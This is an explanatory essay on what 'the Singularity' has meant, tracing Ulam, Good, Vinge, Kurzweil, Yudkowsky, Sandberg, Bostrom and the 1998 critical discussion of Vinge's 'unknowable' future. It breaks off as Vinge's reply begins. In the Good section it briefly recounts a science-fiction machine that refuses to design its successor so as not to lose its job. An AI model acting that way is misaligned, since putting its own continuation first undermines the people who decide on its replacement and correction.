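# What "the Singularity" means: unpredictable change, specific forecasts, and the charge of shifting between them

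## Where did the word come from, and what did its first users claim?

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point in human history caused by rapid technological progress, in most versions through machines more intelligent than people. Writers since the 1950s have used the word for at least three things: a point past which nobody can predict the future, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and a general acceleration of technology. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word into print in connection with technology in 1958. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied it to superhuman intelligence in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a book in 2005. They did not all mean the same thing by it, and Vinge sometimes switched meanings within a few pages.

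The debate uses three terms from AI research. Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Recursive self-improvement is AI developing better AI, which is in turn better at developing AI. Many people expect this process to take machines from AGI to superintelligence. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives the usual reason: once machines take over the design of smarter machines, human speed no longer limits the work.

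### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the standard example, y = 1/x. When x is 1, y is 1; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000; and as x shrinks toward zero, y grows past any number. At zero, y has no value because division by zero is undefined. Applied to history, x is the time left until some date, and y is a quantity, such as the speed of invention, that grows without limit as the date approaches. By contrast, something that grows exponentially, such as by doubling every year, becomes enormous but is still finite in any given year, however distant.

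In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity property is lost, and added that nothing there has to become infinite. The V-shaped graph of the absolute value of x is a simple example. At zero the function equals 0, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1, so nobody could have predicted the right side of the graph from the left side alone.

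Physicists use the word for the center of a black hole. When a massive enough star collapses, general relativity implies that its matter ends up at zero volume and infinite density, and the theory can't usefully describe what happens there. The event horizon is a boundary some distance out from the center. Not even light can escape from inside it, so an outside observer can't see in. The horizon has a definite size, and nothing becomes infinite there.

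So the black hole offers two images: a center where a quantity goes to infinity, and a horizon that limits what an observer can see but implies nothing about how fast anything is growing. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, proposes that Kurzweil's Singularity would be better named after the horizon for this reason. It adds that the horizon looks different to different observers, and that to someone falling in, it always appears to be further down. If that picture is right, people living through the change might never reach an edge, because at each date they could see a little further ahead.

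### Acceleration and the intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1965

The first text to use the word in this sense is an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Von Neumann was a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing, and Ulam had been his friend for 25 years. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

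This sentence is Ulam's summary of an undated talk with von Neumann, and Ulam doesn't make clear which of them came up with the word. Later writers have attributed the sentence to von Neumann, and Kurzweil prints most of it in quotation marks as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying". Ulam (1957) told J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. There was still time for changes, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording. The passage doesn't mention machine intelligence. Just before the sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might some day lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

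"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x goes to infinity near zero, so mathematicians call zero a pole of that function. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers approaches no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That would suit a future nobody can forecast, but Ulam gives no sign of having intended it, and "essential" may be there only for emphasis. On the next page, however, he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his political forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known, and it can carry the function up to a singularity but not through it. Ulam doesn't connect the two remarks, but it seems plausible that his readers in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical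 Society* would have associated the word "singularity" with the failure of extrapolation as well as with rapid growth.

Taken at face value, Ulam's sentence describes accelerating change that ends in a break with the past. He does not say that life after the break would be unpredictable.

The argument about machines came seven years later and without the word. The British statistician I. J. Good had given talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963, and Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, sets out the reasoning in a single paragraph:

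1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Most writers would now call this superintelligence.)
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
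5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument needs more support for the step from a machine that can design a better machine to an intelligence explosion. If people build an ultraintelligent machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it is reasonable to think it could improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. For an explosion to follow, each improved machine must also be a better designer, and the gains must not shrink too fast. If the first redesign adds half of the original ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, every machine is better than the one before, but none reaches twice the ability of the first. Good's definition doesn't exclude this case, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Good did notice that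 a machine able to design a better one might not do it. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

Another objection came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, he wrote, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Much of his case depends on this guess, because his main argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than people. He was half joking about the stakes. He took an estimate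 that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he warned that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. In the same passage of his conclusions, he adds that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". Elsewhere he declines to guess what principles machines built by ultraintelligent machines will use. Unpredictability is therefore part of Good's account too, but as a result of the explosion, which he expects to follow from the ability that defines the machine.

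### Vinge joins the word to the machines

Vinge recalled in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His 900-word piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 is the earliest use cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, which reprints the key paragraph. Vinge wrote in the piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which people would no longer be able to understand the world.

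In this paragraph, Vinge attributes the event to greater intelligence and calls it a singularity because nobody can see through it. (The physics is slightly off, since a black hole's horizon, not its center, blocks an outsider's view.) He doesn't mention a chain of machines designing better machines. As evidence, he drew on his own work as a fiction writer, complaining that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

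In stories he wrote between 1984 and 1986, characters return from being shut away outside time to find everyone else gone from Earth. They work out that, just before the disappearance, innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days. In the Long Now Foundation's retelling, they define the Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This is milder than the 1983 comparison to a black hole, because it leaves open the possibility that the new models might work.

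Other writers soon used the word to mean rapid technological change, without the claim about superhuman intelligence. In a passage from a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also reprints, the Singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The passage credits the idea to Vinge, with his name garbled, but doesn't mention a superhuman mind.

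The fullest early statement is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium held that March. It opens with the forecast that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly after. Vinge lists four ways this could happen:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
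- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

Only one of these routes is an AI project in the usual sense, and Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, and he based his forecast of a date mainly on hardware's steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

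Vinge then argues that progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence will be much faster, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't include the creation of still greater intelligences in still less time. He quotes Good at length and adds his own analogy. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can simulate designs in their heads instead of trying them out in the world. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

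A little earlier, Vinge used "this event" to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence. By the time he says it is fair to call "this event" a singularity, he has been describing its results, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In the next sentence he describes the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Within about half a page, he uses the word for an act of creation, a process of growth and a failure of human understanding. He expected them to arrive together, which probably explains why he felt no need to choose between them.

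Vinge also gives two accounts of what is essential to the Singularity. After quoting Ulam, he remarks that von Neumann seems to have been "thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman minds, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, there would only be a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. A few pages later he imagines a world in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. Nothing wakes up in that world, so there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

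Vinge's own list of routes to superhuman intelligence shows that it could arrive without a runaway. If biologists raised human intelligence well above its present ceiling, but each further step took a generation of research and another generation of children growing up, there would be superhuman minds but little or no runaway. The Singularity would then have happened according to one of Vinge's statements but not the other.

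The paper's best-known phrase describes a feeling among writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. Vinge later argues that there should be such a wall by distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster; at a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute. A "strongly superhuman" mind is better in kind. Vinge suggests that a dog's mind run at very high speed might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog time, and humans could be in the dog's position relative to a strongly superhuman mind.

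Yet he also believes that thinking about strong superhumanity yields "our best guesses" about the world after the Singularity. He guesses that its inhabitants will exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and that pieces of a self may be copied and merged. He calls these "essential features" of the Singularity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can see past it.

All these quotations come from the symposium text. Another version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, has no abstract and differs slightly in wording, including in a couple of places that affect what he says about prediction. In the symposium text, all previous rules are thrown away "from the human point of view", a qualification the other version omits. The symposium text also has "our models" discarded, where the other version has "our old models", which sounds more like the characters in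 his fiction, who expected to find new ones. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they give slightly different impressions of whether Vinge meant unknowable to present-day humans or unknowable to anyone.

He was blunter in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted online by Elon University, where he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2005 talk, after answering critics on this issue in 1998, he described what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He had also come to read his own concern into the 1958 obituary. In the 2001 recollection, he credits von Neumann with the idea that progress would make the situation "unknowable", a word Ulam did not use. He says that he and von Neumann differ over the cause, which for him is the creation of something smarter than humans.

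Vinge never claimed certainty that the Singularity would come. In 1993 he wrote that maybe it wouldn't happen at all, and described a 1992 workshop where participants' estimates of how much more powerful the human brain was than the largest computers ranged from a thousand times to ten billion times. He conceded that if the highest estimates were right, there might never be a Singularity. But he argued that if it could happen, it would, because any government that forbade it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

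In 2005 he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon. The most likely of the non-catastrophic scenarios could still have a probability well under one half. He also suggested that the Singularity might fail to happen if the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what programs can do, so decades of exponential growth in chips would produce only slow, steady progress in software.

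The 2005 talk adds a distinction missing from the earlier texts. In a "hard takeoff" the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. In a "soft takeoff" it takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A black hole's horizon is sharp, so a soft takeoff fits the original image rather badly. Vinge named Kurzweil as one of those who expected a soft takeoff.

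### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Vinge's Singularity was a point in time rather than a period, and it had a different cause. The key idea, Kurzweil writes, is that the pace of technological change is accelerating and the power of technology is growing exponentially. His account includes machines that redesign themselves too fast for unaided humans to keep up, but they are entries in a long list of principles that also covers brain scanning and nanotechnology. He expects humans and machines to merge, after which there will be no distinction between them, whereas Good's intelligence explosion leaves human intelligence far behind.

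In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives the mathematical and physical meanings of the word and then concedes that his own forecast fits the mathematical one poorly. Growth will look vertical, but the rates "will still be finite", and there is no actual discontinuity, because he is describing an exponential, which, unlike 1/x, never reaches infinity. In the epilogue, he argues that the analogy with physics survives, because quantum mechanics rules out true infinities and a black hole's singularity also involves only unimaginably large values. This saves the analogy but weakens it considerably, since any large enough number would now qualify. His dates and rates of growth are a separate matter and can be tested.

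Kurzweil treats the horizon similarly. Some would say that people cannot look past it and make complete sense of what lies beyond, and he accepts this as "one reason" for the name. He himself finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see beyond it, and he predicts that the intelligence on the other side will still represent human civilization and will go on to fill the universe. In his view, history appears to break only from the viewpoint of unenhanced humans, who will see further as they become smarter.

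### Definition or consequence?

None of these texts settles whether unpredictability is part of what "the Singularity" means or only something the writers expected to come with it. Vinge's 1983 comparison to a black hole and his 1993 statement that our old models must be discarded read like definitions. When he instead calls superhumanity or the runaway the essence of the Singularity, unpredictability becomes an effect, as it was for Good. For Kurzweil, it is a partial and temporary effect.

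Whether unpredictability defines the Singularity or is a consequence of it affects what could count against the idea. Suppose that machines far more intelligent than people arrive and the following decades turn out roughly as informed observers expected. If unpredictability is the definition, there has been no Singularity. If it is a consequence, the Singularity has happened and one forecast about it was mistaken. A definition based on unpredictability alone would also include any upheaval that made every forecast worthless, such as a nuclear war, even if no superhuman minds were involved. Vinge plainly didn't want that, because in the *Omni* piece a nuclear war is what keeps the future intelligible.

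## How many different claims does the word cover?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen of them did. Their comments make up *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and the one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom deals with the word itself. Different authors used "the singularity" for different things, Bostrom complained, and sometimes the same author did so on different occasions. He found at least three claims behind it:

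- Verticality: technological development at some point becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create artificial intelligence beyond the human level.
- Unpredictability: there is a time beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Verticality resembles accelerating change, the claim that technological progress as a whole speeds up along a regular curve, but it concerns only the speed that progress reaches. A sudden leap after a century of slow progress would count as verticality even without a regular curve leading up to it.

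Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims, but couldn't tell whether Vinge meant all three as part of the definition. Bostrom's own examples are a little ambiguous too. If people developed nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules, without superintelligence, he would expect very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because people would still need years to design complicated products. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought there might still be a singularity, since important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. In both examples he treats superintelligence as the likely cause and very fast change as the test, although he had just listed them as separate meanings. Vinge agreed about nanotechnology, and replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

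Another contributor, the writer Damien Broderick, reported a different set of three that came from Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a "transcension", people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting their bodies and minds or moving their minds into computers. At an "inflexion point", progress reaches its top speed and begins to slow down. A "prediction horizon" is the date after which people today can't predict or understand much of what happens, because it gets too strange. Broderick noted that the horizon and the transcension look somewhat alike, but only because of our ignorance.

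Only the prediction horizon is on both Bostrom's list and Sandberg's. The inflexion point is almost the opposite of runaway progress, because progress slows after it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

The best-known classification comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted discussions of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

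The core claim of the accelerating change school is that people wrongly expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate.

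The core claim of the event horizon school, which Yudkowsky associated with Vinge, is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a world with smarter minds would be different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that you can't know what a superhuman intelligence would do unless you are at least that smart yourself. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play chess as well as it did. On this view, the future is "absolutely unpredictable" once smarter-than-human minds arrive.

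Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim, much like Good's argument, is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself. This feedback could be weak, but the strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 1.1, then 100 improvements lead to 110 more, those lead to 121, and so on until some limit stops the growth. If it is 0.9, the 100 lead to 90, then 81, and the process dies out after about 1,000 improvements in total. In Yudkowsky's strong claim, progress would also run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before it met physical limits.

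Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can make that forecast, because it requires guessing what superhuman minds will do. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is too slow, because human engineers produced the past doublings and faster designers would not keep to their schedule.

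Smooth curves and an event horizon contradict each other only for dates after superhuman minds arrive. A forecaster could use a curve to estimate when that will happen and then decline to predict what follows. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his dates on hardware and described an opaque wall beyond them. Smooth curves are also compatible with an intelligence explosion until superhuman minds arrive. After that, a forecaster could switch to a steeper curve, but a record of what human engineers achieved doesn't show how steep it should be.

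Yudkowsky gives no example of a conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but there is one. The strong explosion claim is a forecast that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they approach the limits of physics. If the future after their arrival is absolutely unpredictable, nobody has a basis for that forecast. Both claims could turn out to be true, because an explosion could happen without anyone having been able to foresee it, but it makes little sense to assert them together.

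Yudkowsky took the event horizon to be the original meaning because Vinge coined the term, but Ulam's 1958 sentence is older and closer to accelerating change. People are also hard to assign to a single school. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, places Vinge in both the event horizon and the intelligence explosion schools, which fits Vinge's texts better than Yudkowsky's assignment does. The futurist John Smart, whom Yudkowsky lists under accelerating change, is also hard to place. In the definition Danaylov reprints, Smart expects ever faster change to end in technology that develops itself, surpasses human minds and improves almost instantly from our point of view. If only one of these happens first, he expects the rest soon after. But he disagrees with those who say that events after this point must be incomprehensible to existing humans.

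### Nine meanings, or two conditions

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later expanded his list to nine meanings:

- accelerating change, with the economy and society changing along with technology
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the development of the next ones
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
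- a phase transition to a new form of organization, such as posthumans or artificial minds taking humanity's place
- a complexity disaster, in which a more and more interconnected world gains in wealth but becomes unstable, until a crisis changes how it works
- an inflexion point
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time

As Sandberg says, few if any people believe in infinite progress, but it is the meaning the word most readily suggests to a mathematician. He complains that some people dismiss every version of the Singularity as physically impossible because of this meaning. Each meaning can also vary in scope and speed. The change might involve a single system or small group, or the whole economy. It might happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history, so two people who both expect an intelligence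 explosion could disagree about whether it will take an afternoon or a century.

The definition of the Singularity as an inflexion point deserves more attention than Yudkowsky gave it. He had seen it in an old list of questions and answers from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, and objected that it had no premises and no consequences. Sandberg supplies both by assuming that useful knowledge is finite and that discoveries become harder as less of it remains. A simple equation for this makes the rate of discovery proportional both to what people already know and to what is left. Knowledge then grows almost exponentially at first, fastest when people know half of what there is to know, and ever more slowly after that. If this is right, Kurzweil's description roughly fits the past but not the future. The inflexion point could even have passed unnoticed. One attempt to fit such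 a curve to the history of physics, which Sandberg cites, put the midpoint at 1925.

Sandberg reduces the nine to "three major groupings": accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credits Bostrom with noticing these first, but Bostrom's three were slightly different. Bostrom listed superintelligence without saying how it would come about, while Sandberg ties it to an intelligence explosion.

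*Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) describes a case in which some of these claims hold and others don't, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If people are at 100 on some scale, and machines are at 10 and gain 2 points a year, machines draw level after 45 years and eventually exceed people by any margin. Progress never speeds up, and no machine needs to improve itself. The overtaking might still feel sudden, because people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. Sandberg counts the linear takeover as a model of superintelligence and of a phase transition, but not of accelerating change or an intelligence explosion.

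Each meaning also needs its own evidence. Researchers have collected historical data on population, economic output and major inventions to try to show that change is accelerating. Sandberg points out that such studies assume a large process already under way, so they probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. This seems right, because even a perfect record of accelerating change up to today would not show whether a machine will be able to improve itself or whether anyone will be able to foresee the results.

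In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues look for what the different accounts have in common. They distinguish a scenario in which software becomes superintelligent by improving itself in an intelligence explosion from one in which people enhance their own minds and bodies until they become a superintelligent posthuman race. Accounts of the Singularity disagree about its causes, consequences and timescale, and about whether it is an event or a period. The editors admit that this casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent. They therefore count a text as being about a technological singularity if and only if it describes both acceleration and discontinuity.

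Both conditions are ambiguous. Acceleration can mean that technology speeds up on the way to the Singularity, as in Kurzweil's curves, or that progress speeds up once the Singularity has started, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a chapter for the same volume, rely only on the second kind. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, they do not assume that Moore's law will continue or that progress will accelerate rather than slow down. They argue instead that many different paths could lead to an intelligence explosion, just as eyes evolved along many separate lines.

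Eden and colleagues use "discontinuity" both for a turning point in history and for a barrier to what people can predict or understand, and this ambiguity matters more here. A turning point need not be a barrier. For example, a government can announce a new constitution years in advance and transform the country on a date everyone knows. Their two conditions therefore help decide which essays belong in a book, but essays that meet both can still make any of several different claims.

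### Which claims imply which?

Four claims recur in these classifications: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and a prediction horizon. The table compares them in pairs. Two claims are independent if either could be true without the other. The imagined worlds show that this is possible, not that it is likely. The table uses the version of the prediction horizon in which present models give no useful forecast.

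| Pair of claims | Relation | A world where only the first is true | A world where only the second is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change; superintelligence | Independent | Medicine, energy and computing improve faster every decade, but each machine is good at only one kind of work. | Machines gain the same amount of ability every year and eventually leave people far behind, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. |
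| Accelerating change; intelligence explosion | Independent | Better instruments make human researchers faster and faster for a century, and no machine ever redesigns itself. | Technology has been slowing down for decades when one laboratory writes a program that can improve itself, and its abilities shoot up within weeks. |
| Accelerating change; prediction horizon | Independent, but the strong claims conflict over dates beyond the horizon | Every major technology follows its curve, and forecasts a century ahead turn out roughly right. | Technology barely improves, but politics becomes so unstable that no forecast beyond ten years is worth having. |
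| Intelligence explosion; superintelligence | Good's explosion implies superintelligence, but superintelligence does not imply an explosion | None, because Good's explosion starts with a machine that already far surpasses people. | Engineers take eighty years to build a superintelligent machine, and the machine takes eighty more to design a slightly better one. |
| Intelligence explosion; prediction horizon | Independent, but nobody can consistently forecast an explosion from beyond the horizon | A program becomes superintelligent within a month and then spends decades carrying out plans that its designers had already published. | Human researchers invent a cheap machine that can make almost anything, and nobody can tell what it will do to work, trade or war. |
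| Superintelligence; prediction horizon | Independent | Over sixty years machines overtake human experts in one field after another, close to the expected dates, and society changes much as forecasters had said it would. | Parents begin to choose their children's personalities, and within two generations no earlier model of human behavior works, though nobody is much cleverer. |

The only implication in the table, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence, depends on Good's definition. If "intelligence explosion" means any rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence, one could take a program from the level of an insect to the level of a dog and then stop. An explosion could then happen without superintelligence, and the two claims would be independent, like most of the other pairs.

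The claims are logically independent, but one can still make another more likely. Faster progress in computing could bring superintelligence sooner, and a machine that improved itself within weeks would leave less time to study it, which would probably make its effects harder to foresee. Yudkowsky's core claims support each other in this sense. But each of these links is an empirical claim that could be false, so someone who believes all four claims needs to defend the links or argue for each claim separately. Sandberg thinks much of the confusion comes from conflating things that will likely, but not necessarily, happen in parallel.

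### Would a predictable superintelligence count?

Bostrom asked whether unpredictability is part of the definition of the Singularity. He imagined a world where verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability did not. He called the question purely verbal, but thought it useful to answer so that people wouldn't talk past each other.

Whether this world contains a singularity depends on the definition. The strong event horizon claim, used as a definition, excludes it. Kurzweil's definition includes it, because he never required the change to be unforeseeable. A recent definition by the philosopher David Thorstad also leaves out prediction. He defines the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. It is unclear whether this world meets the two conditions in *Singularity Hypotheses*,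 because the event would be a turning point but not a barrier to prediction.

Vinge's 1998 replies also leave open whether a prediction horizon is part of the definition. He wrote that it was "part of what I wanted to convey" with the term, but what a speaker wants to convey may not be part of the definition. For example, someone who calls a storm "biblical" means to convey that it is frightening, but it would be the same storm if nobody were afraid.

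In the last row of the table, superintelligence arrives slowly and predictably. This case is harder than Bostrom's because it also lacks verticality. Kurzweil's definition would now exclude it, since he requires very rapid change. Michael Anissimov, another writer Danaylov quotes, defines the Singularity by a greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress, so his definition would probably exclude it too. Thorstad's definition would cover it only if a change spread over sixty years could be a discontinuity. Of the definitions considered here, only those that require superintelligence alone clearly apply. Yet whether or not anyone called it the Singularity, by the end of those sixty years people would have to live with machines that far exceeded the best human minds in practically every field.

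## What did Vinge concede when critics pressed him in 1998?

In the discussion Robin Hanson organized in 1998, Vinge's critics objected most often to his claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable. Hanson had already been arguing about this on the Extropians' mailing list, where he complained in July that some members seemed to reject any inquiry into what comes after the Singularity. One of them, Dan Clemmensen, answered that Hanson's own predictions started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives.

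Hanson (1998) set out the format in August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*: comments of up to 1,500 words, a written reply from Vinge, and then two weeks of open debate on the list. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names the 34 people he invited. They included I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson and Hans Moravec, but none of these four was among the thirteen who wrote. Hanson told the list that he wanted a deeper critical discussion than usual, not a "meet the author session". Vinge was likely to play only a small part in the open debate. He had warned that his university work might make him "slow and/or brief", as Hanson (1998) reported in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

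### The objections to "unknowable"

The critics had in mind Vinge's phrase "opaque wall across the future," from his 1993 paper, and his later remark that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity.

Bostrom, who had listed unpredictability as one of three separate meanings of the word, thought it a very strong claim. If it is true, people know little about the world after the Singularity and have no way of finding out more. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they couldn't tell how their actions would affect the world after it. The future might really be that hard to influence, but the claim is awkward for anyone who also wants people to prepare, as Vinge did.

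Bostrom then made his own predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought we should be able to predict some of their behavior using economic reasoning. And if a superintelligence keeps the values its creators gave it, we could predict a good deal by working out who will build it and what they want. This last argument works only if the builders give it the values they intend, and Bostrom noted that a serious mistake could give it different ones. He also accepted that we might be unable to imagine what life in such a world would feel like. In that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he thought we could still predict much of their behavior.

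Hanson attacked the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds fall on a single scale of intelligence and that nobody can understand a mind much higher on it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have general language, so someone could explain to them even concepts of mind that nobody has thought of yet. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson saw no sharp horizon, writing that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual."

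Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, made a similar argument with computers. A machine with 4 kilobytes of memory differs from one with 16 megabytes in capacity and speed, but both are general-purpose computers, while a wristwatch is not. Sullivan saw no reason to believe in minds that differ from ours the way a computer differs from a wristwatch, though he accepted that some ideas might be too large for a human memory.

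That exception is more serious than Sullivan made it sound. Suppose a person would need ten years of explanation to understand a superintelligence's plan, but the plan takes a week to carry out. The person could understand the plan in principle but could not have predicted the result. Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to doubt that superhuman minds would be permanently beyond our understanding, but weaker reasons to think we could forecast what they will do.

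In a selection from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney questioned the claim that humans will understand posthumans no better than insects understand humans. Insects don't understand anything in the human sense, so he asked how well their instincts cope with us. He thought they cope fairly well, because butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and fleas and lice have thrived at our expense. By analogy, people might correctly predict the few aspects of posthuman behavior that they can represent at all. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a butterfly's instincts don't cover insecticide, which may matter more to the butterfly than everything its instincts get right.

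Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Nielsen held that people can predict something about the future as long as they have grounds for thinking some possible futures more likely than others.

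They clearly have some grounds, because physics makes certain futures very unlikely. Relativity appears to rule out faster-than-light signals, even for a superintelligence. In 1982 two groups used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover limits on future machines without knowing what the machines will be like. Nielsen added an example from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Nielsen wrote that neither ordinary nor quantum computers could do this efficiently, so a superintelligence would be unable to solve even modest cases.

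These examples refute the claim that nothing is predictable, but Nielsen admitted that such limits are arguably not the most interesting thing to know. Most people would rather know what will happen to governments, jobs and families, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about those.

Anders Sandberg had complained that too many conversations ended with someone announcing that we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as religious believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". As Broderick quoted him, Sandberg was criticizing the "transcension", in which people turn into something unknowable. Hanson applied the remark to Vinge's word "unknowable", which he said had become a mental block for many smart people. Some of Vinge's fans rebuked others for trying to analyze the period after the Singularity, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

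### Vinge's answer

Vinge replied to the commentators one by one. He admitted that his conjectures and scenarios, taken together, were not consistent, and so he offered two points as his starting place:

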